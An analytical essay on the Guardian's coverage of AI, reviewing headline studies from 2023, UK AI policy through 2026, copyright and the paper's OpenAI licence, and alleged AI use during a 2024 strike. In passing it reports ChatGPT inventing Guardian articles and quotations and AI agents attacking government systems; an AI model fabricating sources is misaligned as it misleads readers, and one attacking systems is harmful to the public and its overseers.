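A sentence with a danger word may describe AI as the remedy, so two coders read 200 of these sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other, in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from fraud, abuse and other specific misuses. The share of sentences about vague threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one coder and from 16% to 30.5% for the other.

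These figures don't fit a simple version of the distraction argument, since coverage of concrete misuse and coverage of vague threats grew together. But email fraud and cheating in exams are not the harms DAIR had in mind, and the published categories don't show whether coverage of discrimination or exploited labour rose or fell.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the Guardian. The danger figures pool results from several outlets, so a change in the mix of outlets could explain part of the rise, as with Nguyen and Hekman's tone scores. The mix changed a great deal. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before ChatGPT's launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little by then.

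### Headlines in ten newspapers

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied the same twelve months and found what looks like the opposite. They collected 1,682 headlines about AI from one national and one regional newspaper in each of Britain, the United States, Spain, France and Germany. The Guardian is the only one of these newspapers also on Ryazanov and colleagues' list. Headlines rose from 273 before ChatGPT's launch to 1,409 after it, with the Guardian and the New York Times publishing the most. The Guardian had 54 before the launch and 4.93 times as many after, or about 266. Roe and Perkins found only 97 for January to May. They searched a different database and didn't count December, but the gap suggests that none of these totals is a reliable measure of the Guardian's output.

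What they measured was "AI anxiety", the unease that comes from presenting AI as something alien that acts on its own and that nobody controls. By this definition an exaggerated promise can be as misleading as an exaggerated threat, so Klein's salvation myth would count as well as the end of the world. They scored each headline on nine features. These include whether AI is the grammatical agent, whether it has a verb that normally belongs to humans, whether the headline raises a fear such as AI replacing people, and whether it uses pronouns or the future tense. A headline that names no particular person, place or organisation also scores higher. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of features that vary most across the sample, reduced the nine to three components:

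index = C₁ + C₂ + C₃, rescaled to run from 0 to 10

where each C is a weighted sum of the features. After the launch the index fell by 6.82% in the national papers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones. The Guardian's fell by 6.23%, but over the whole year it was still among the three highest of the ten, with the Manchester Evening News and the New York Times. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute the Guardian's high level partly to critical opinion articles by well-known names, and partly to headlines written for a worldwide online audience, with more questions and more direct address to the reader. So articles like Klein's, which attack the hype, may have helped to raise the paper's anxiety score.

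I would not put much weight on a 6% fall measured from 54 headlines. The nine features are also only loosely related to each other, with a reliability score of 0.587 where researchers usually want at least 0.7. The regional rise is larger than the rise in any of the four regional papers for which the study gives a figure. Part of it probably comes from a change in how many headlines each paper supplied. Judging by the study's growth rates, La Voz de Galicia, the calmest of the ten papers, supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch but only about a third afterwards.

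They suggest that anxiety rose at newspapers that suddenly started covering the subject, and stayed flat or fell at those whose reporters already knew it. That would fit the Guardian, but it doesn't fit the American papers. The New York Times and the San Francisco Chronicle both published almost eleven times as many headlines as before, yet the index fell at the Times and rose by half at the Chronicle.

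### How both findings can hold

Two Guardian headlines show how little the measures have in common. "Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts" is about the worst thing that could happen, and Ryazanov and colleagues would count the word "risk" as danger. In the anxiety index, it would score on the fear it raises but on few of the other features, because the experts are the ones speaking and the headline contains no question or direct address. The Eurovision headline is harmless and contains no danger word, but it has several of those other features, since ChatGPT is the agent, "wrote" is a human verb, and the headline ends with a question about what "you" think.

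A newspaper could therefore report more warnings in its articles while its headlines made AI sound less like a creature with a will of its own. This fits the monthly figures, in which the anxiety index began to fall in March, when the pause letter came out. Negative headlines also became 58.84% more common across all ten newspapers in a separate test of emotional tone, though positive ones still outnumbered them. The studies' results may also differ because their samples have only one newspaper in common.

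Roe and Perkins provide the most direct evidence about the Guardian, because they sorted 671 British headlines by theme and published the results for each outlet.

| Theme | Guardian (97 headlines) | All outlets (671 headlines) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impending danger | 32% | 37% |
| Explanation | 37% | 26% |
| Harmful uses and failures | 14% | 11% |
| Benefits | 5% | 13% |
| Experiments with AI | 6% | 4% |
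| Humour | 5% | 4% |
| Unclassified | 0% | 5% |

The Guardian had a slightly smaller share of headlines about impending danger than the British press as a whole, and a much smaller share than the Times (47%) or the Daily Star (50%). It had a larger share of explanatory headlines than most outlets, but the smallest share about benefits of any outlet in the study. Roe and Perkins suggest that left-leaning papers like the Guardian paid more attention to ethical problems, and cite its headlines on harmful uses, but the Independent and the right-leaning Daily Mail both had a larger share of these.

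Their danger theme also covers more than extinction. It includes a Daily Mail headline about robots putting a quarter of jobs at risk. They began counting in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they have no earlier figure to compare with the Guardian's 32%, and the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT changed the paper's coverage.

### How negative is the news in general?

The cautious tone of AI coverage may partly reflect how journalists report news in general. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary moral, such as one about risk or responsibility. Adjusting for how negative the articles were reduced the gap to 5.0 points. North American articles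 that mentioned AI without being about it were more negative than those about it, at 40.8% against 33.1%. Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of reporting news negatively.

The adjustment may go too far. In their published prompts, they ask the models how a story represents AI, not how gloomy it is overall, so subtracting the answer may remove some of the caution they wanted to explain. They studied no British newspaper, but the general point still applies to the Guardian. The fact that a third of its AI headlines warn of danger is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its headlines about banks or hospitals do the same. But a constant habit of gloom can explain only the level of caution. General gloom could explain a rise between two halves of the same year only if the rest of the news had grown gloomier too.

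The studies also stopped counting early. Roe and Perkins's study ends on 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement, and those by Ryazanov and colleagues and by Sanguinetti and Palomo end a day later. Their data covers the period of the pause letter and Hinton's departure, but not the summer's arguments over the statement or the autumn run-up to the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Coverage was still growing when the studies ended. The ten newspapers published 446 AI headlines in May, ten times as many as in the previous November.

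## What has the Guardian covered since the first AI summit, and what is its own stake?

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after the end of the period covered by the last of these studies. South Korea hosted the next one in 2024, France in 2025 and India in February 2026. AI also affected the Guardian directly during these years. Its publisher blocked OpenAI from collecting its articles and later sold OpenAI the right to use them, and its own journalists accused management of using AI against a strike.

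### From safety to growth and back

The hosts called Bletchley a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit and Delhi an "impact" summit. A newspaper that only reported what governments said at each one would have shifted its coverage from catastrophic risk towards investment and national advantage, even if no editor had chosen to make that change.

British politics took a similar course. On 13 January 2025 the Guardian published the main points of an AI action plan from Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Ball (2026) links to that article in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* to show that Starmer expected economic growth to depend partly on AI. The government chose the theme, so the article is weak evidence of what the Guardian itself thought important. In *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), published after Starmer resigned, the foreign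 affairs institute Chatham House urged the next prime minister to strengthen Britain's "tech sovereignty" through national strengths and alliances.

Safety became a central political issue again that autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said AI companies had failed to "act responsibly", and there were reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harms. The same dispute divided researchers over the pause letter in 2023.

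Britain still had no AI law of its own after years of delay to a promised bill. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the chair of a House of Commons committee in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, Narayan said at the Labour Party conference that there was no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

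The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee disagreed. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British regulation. The gaps include no legal powers to examine a company's models, no independent checks on its safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a dangerous system.

Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer in July, chose an international agreement instead. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

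- People can control AI systems and tell when they are going wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third parts overlap with the committee's list, but the committee wanted them in British law, while Burnham asked companies to cooperate. Two days before the announcement, Burnham had asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what governments should do.

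A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). The worry is that a company could escape the law by not offering its model in Britain. This is a serious objection to a power to block a release, but it is less convincing against a duty to report incidents, which a company could meet without changing or withholding its model.

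### Who has to ask permission

Narayan also told the party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass or escape human control. The minister said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, called this an overstatement. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies anything else in Britain, the owner can sue for infringement, but a criminal prosecution is unlikely. A newspaper therefore has to discover that a company copied its articles and then pay for a lawsuit.

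It also has to show where the copying took place. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, alleging that the company had trained its image generator on Getty's pictures. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and it dropped that part of the claim.

Starmer's government had proposed reversing the rule, so that AI companies could train on published work unless its owner opted out. The proposal set off a long fight in Parliament over the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which passed without settling the matter. Buyers was still describing the older rule in October 2026.

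The case for an opt-out is mostly practical. Companies train language models on so many texts that finding and paying every owner is difficult and expensive, as Buyers acknowledges, and a strict British rule may send the training abroad. The case against it is that it protects less than it seems to. A newspaper can block a company's software from its own website, but it can't do much about copies of its articles elsewhere, and refusing now doesn't change models that companies have already trained. GPT-2, for example, was trained on Guardian articles long before anyone offered publishers a way to refuse.

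The Guardian's publisher would lose bargaining power under an opt-out, because developers have less reason to pay for work they are allowed to use by default. The paper's reporters were therefore covering a dispute in which their employer had money at stake.

### The Guardian and OpenAI

In June 2023 the Guardian published three principles on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other material. According to Tobitt's *Generative AI and The Guardian*, a journalist who wanted to use it had to explain how readers would benefit, get an editor's approval and tell readers about it. The use also had to improve the work and serve the paper's mission. Under the third principle, the Guardian would judge AI tools by how far their makers had considered "permissions, transparency and fair reward", so its ethical rules included its commercial case for payment.

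The Guardian had a particular reason to be careful, because ChatGPT was citing Guardian articles that had never existed. Researchers and students kept writing to ask for these articles, and staff searched the archive and the lists of deleted stories without finding them. Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, said ChatGPT had credited them to real journalists who covered those subjects. GPT-2 had invented politicians' quotations in much the same way.

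Moran was enthusiastic about the technology all the same. Tools could write headlines "pretty successfully", especially in a fixed format, but sometimes made up quotations even when asked to copy one from a text. Someone would have to check everything, which would use up much of the time saved. By then the Guardian had tested several uses but put none into production.

On 24 August 2023 the Guardian reported that the New York Times, CNN, Reuters and others had blocked OpenAI's crawler, the software that collects web pages for its models. Jones (2023) credited the story to the Guardian in Fortune the next day. About a week later the Guardian reported that it had blocked the crawler too. A spokesperson quoted in InPublishing's *Guardian blocks OpenAI scraper* said the website's terms had always prohibited taking articles for commercial purposes. The spokesperson also said that the licensing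 team had "mutually beneficial commercial relationships" with developers and that the company looked forward to more of them, so the statement seems to invite licensing deals as much as it refuses unlicensed use.

The Guardian sold OpenAI a licence to use its journalism on 14 February 2025. The deal lets ChatGPT show users attributed summaries and extracts of Guardian articles, including archived ones, with links to the originals. OpenAI (2025) said ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. It also said the Guardian would roll out a business version of ChatGPT across the company to develop products for readers and for its own operations. Press Gazette reported that the Guardian would be paid, but neither it nor OpenAI gave the amount. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention whether it may train new models on the articles.

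One day earlier the Guardian had joined other publishers in a lawsuit against Cohere, a Canadian AI company they accused of using their work without permission. Both actions were consistent with the 2023 principles, since in each the publisher insisted that AI companies pay. But the deal, unlike the lawsuit, also gave it a continuing interest in one AI company. Around the time of the announcement, Press Gazette asked ChatGPT to summarise the day's Guardian news and got 260 words with no link, so the deal's promise of attribution had some value to the paper.

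### Has the money affected the reporting?

The Guardian's financial interests could influence its AI coverage in either direction. A publisher that wants stronger copyright protection might welcome stories about AI companies taking other people's work, but one that OpenAI is paying might prefer gentler stories about OpenAI. The Guardian also competes with chatbots for readers, because people who get a summary from a chatbot may never visit its website. A suspicious reader could find a motive behind almost any article about OpenAI, favourable or not, so a motive alone is weak evidence of bias.

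Nobody appears to have fairly tested whether the Guardian's February 2025 deal with OpenAI affected its coverage, and nothing on record shows that the deal changed a story. That isn't strong evidence of independence, because the most likely effect would be stories that nobody pursued. A fair test would compare Guardian articles about OpenAI before and after the deal, and do the same for newspapers without such a deal. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, would be a useful comparison. The test would also have to separate coverage of OpenAI from coverage of other AI companies, since the news about all of them changed in those years.

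The Guardian attributes its independence to its rules and its ownership. Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) states that commercial considerations, including advertisers' interests, should not influence journalists when they choose and prepare material. Editorial staff may not work on paid content and must disclose anything that could look like a conflict of interest.

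Under the more specific section on corporate interests, journalists should acknowledge the paper's connection with Guardian Media Group where appropriate. The same rule applies to foundations that fund Guardian journalism. The section doesn't mention companies that buy licences, but editors could still use their judgement to require a note about the OpenAI deal under the code's general rule on conflicts.

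Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*, give more weight to ownership. The Guardian has had a trust structure since 1936, has no outside shareholders, and depends heavily on voluntary payments from readers. They argue that this helps protect it from commercial pressure and supports a cautious approach to AI. I find that plausible as an explanation of the newsroom's caution, but less plausible for the licensing deal, which the company made for ordinary commercial reasons. The trust's own staff were also losing confidence in it by then.

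### The strike of December 2024

Journalists at the Guardian and the Observer began a 48-hour strike on 4 December 2024 against the plan to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media. It was the first strike at the Guardian since 1971, according to Phillips (2024) in *Observer staff rally against the sale of their newspaper*. Nearly 500 journalists took part, and the Guardian and Observer branch of the National Union of Journalists said 93% of its members had backed the action. At the end of the second day the strikers learned that the deal had gone through, but they still struck for two more days.

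Managers kept a reduced website and newspaper going during the strike. Tom Davies, one of the strikers, said in London Freelance Branch's *Reform needed at the Guardian* that staff found out afterwards that managers had used an AI tool called Headline Helper. He said this broke an earlier agreement to consult staff and readers before introducing AI. Islington Tribune's *Battle at liberal journalism's beacon* reported an accusation that the editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, had authorised AI headlines to weaken the strike.

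Two labour lawyers, Vogt and Subasinghe, treat the use of AI as established. They quote union members who thought the headlines looked "weird", like those on a mock newspaper in a television drama, but include no reply from management. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi write more cautiously that managers allegedly used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and to describe photographs for people who use screen readers. After publication, they added that management disputes the details, but did not say which ones.

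It therefore remains unclear how much AI did. The accusation comes from the union's side, and odd headlines are poor proof, since a tired manager doing an unfamiliar job can write them without help. The existence of a named tool is better evidence, but the published accounts don't establish whether it suggested headlines to an editor or put them straight onto the website. Moran had said in 2023 that the Guardian "could never automate" headlines, and a tool that only made suggestions would not contradict that.

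Vogt and Subasinghe argue that replacing strikers with AI should count as violating international labour standards. A committee of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, has long held that employers outside essential services may not hire workers to break a strike, but it has never ruled on a case involving AI. Vogt and Subasinghe reason that the rule exists to stop an employer from carrying on as before, so it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program does the strikers' work. The Guardian doesn't fit this argument well, because by Davies's description it put out only a "skeleton" website and paper, and managers who use a tool to speed up their own work are not obviously the same as new workers hired from outside.

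The Guardian has since loosened its rules. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi report that its earlier policy barred publishing AI-generated text and images directly, except in special circumstances. Guidance from March 2026 allows limited uses with a senior editor's permission, such as suggesting image descriptions, analysing parliamentary documents and transcribing audio. The permitted uses now include one of the two alleged during the strike.

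The code now requires approval for any significant use of AI and a clear signal to readers. According to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*, that signal is a footnote, and all staff must take AI training. The 2020 GPT-3 article also carried its explanation in a footnote.

The strike gives the Guardian's journalists a stake separate from the publisher's. Those who report on AI and employment belong to a workforce that has accused its employer of using AI against it. That could make them more alert to such stories elsewhere or less detached about them, and the effect may vary from writer to writer.

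### Did safety give way?

The studies that measured the Guardian's AI coverage end in May 2023, and there seems to be no later content analysis of it. The research therefore can't confirm whether the paper's focus shifted from extinction to investment, copyright and jobs after the Bletchley summit. One newer study, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found that newspapers were more critical of AI than their reputation for hype suggests. But it covers the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil, and stops in September 2023, before the first summit.

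Without a count, it is impossible to tell whether safety received fewer articles or only a smaller share of a growing total. If a newspaper ran 20 safety articles out of 100 about AI in one year and 40 out of 400 in another, safety's share would halve even though the number of safety articles doubled. The subjects also overlap, so a story about agents breaking into government computers belongs under safety, regulation and national security.

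A single late article shows that safety had not disappeared from the Guardian's coverage. On 26 November 2026, four days before Burnham's announcement, the paper published an anonymous comment article, which RealClearPolitics listed the next day in *Trust Me, Big Tech Has Stopped Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026). Writing as someone helping to develop the technology, the contributor said companies were neglecting trust, safeguarding and privacy in favour of "huge profit". "Safety" here covers more than the extinction risk of the 2023 statement, because it includes privacy, which was also at issue in the Royal Free dispute of 2016.

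Under the Guardian News & Media code, editors may commission an anonymous article only in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to the author's livelihood, and a senior editor has to agree. The decision to publish this one therefore took more deliberation than an ordinary comment article would, and it came 21 months after the paper began taking OpenAI's money. But because the article was anonymous, readers couldn't judge how much the author knew or what the author stood to gain. The code includes a similar warning about anonymous quotations, that "their value is decreased when readers cannot assess the source".
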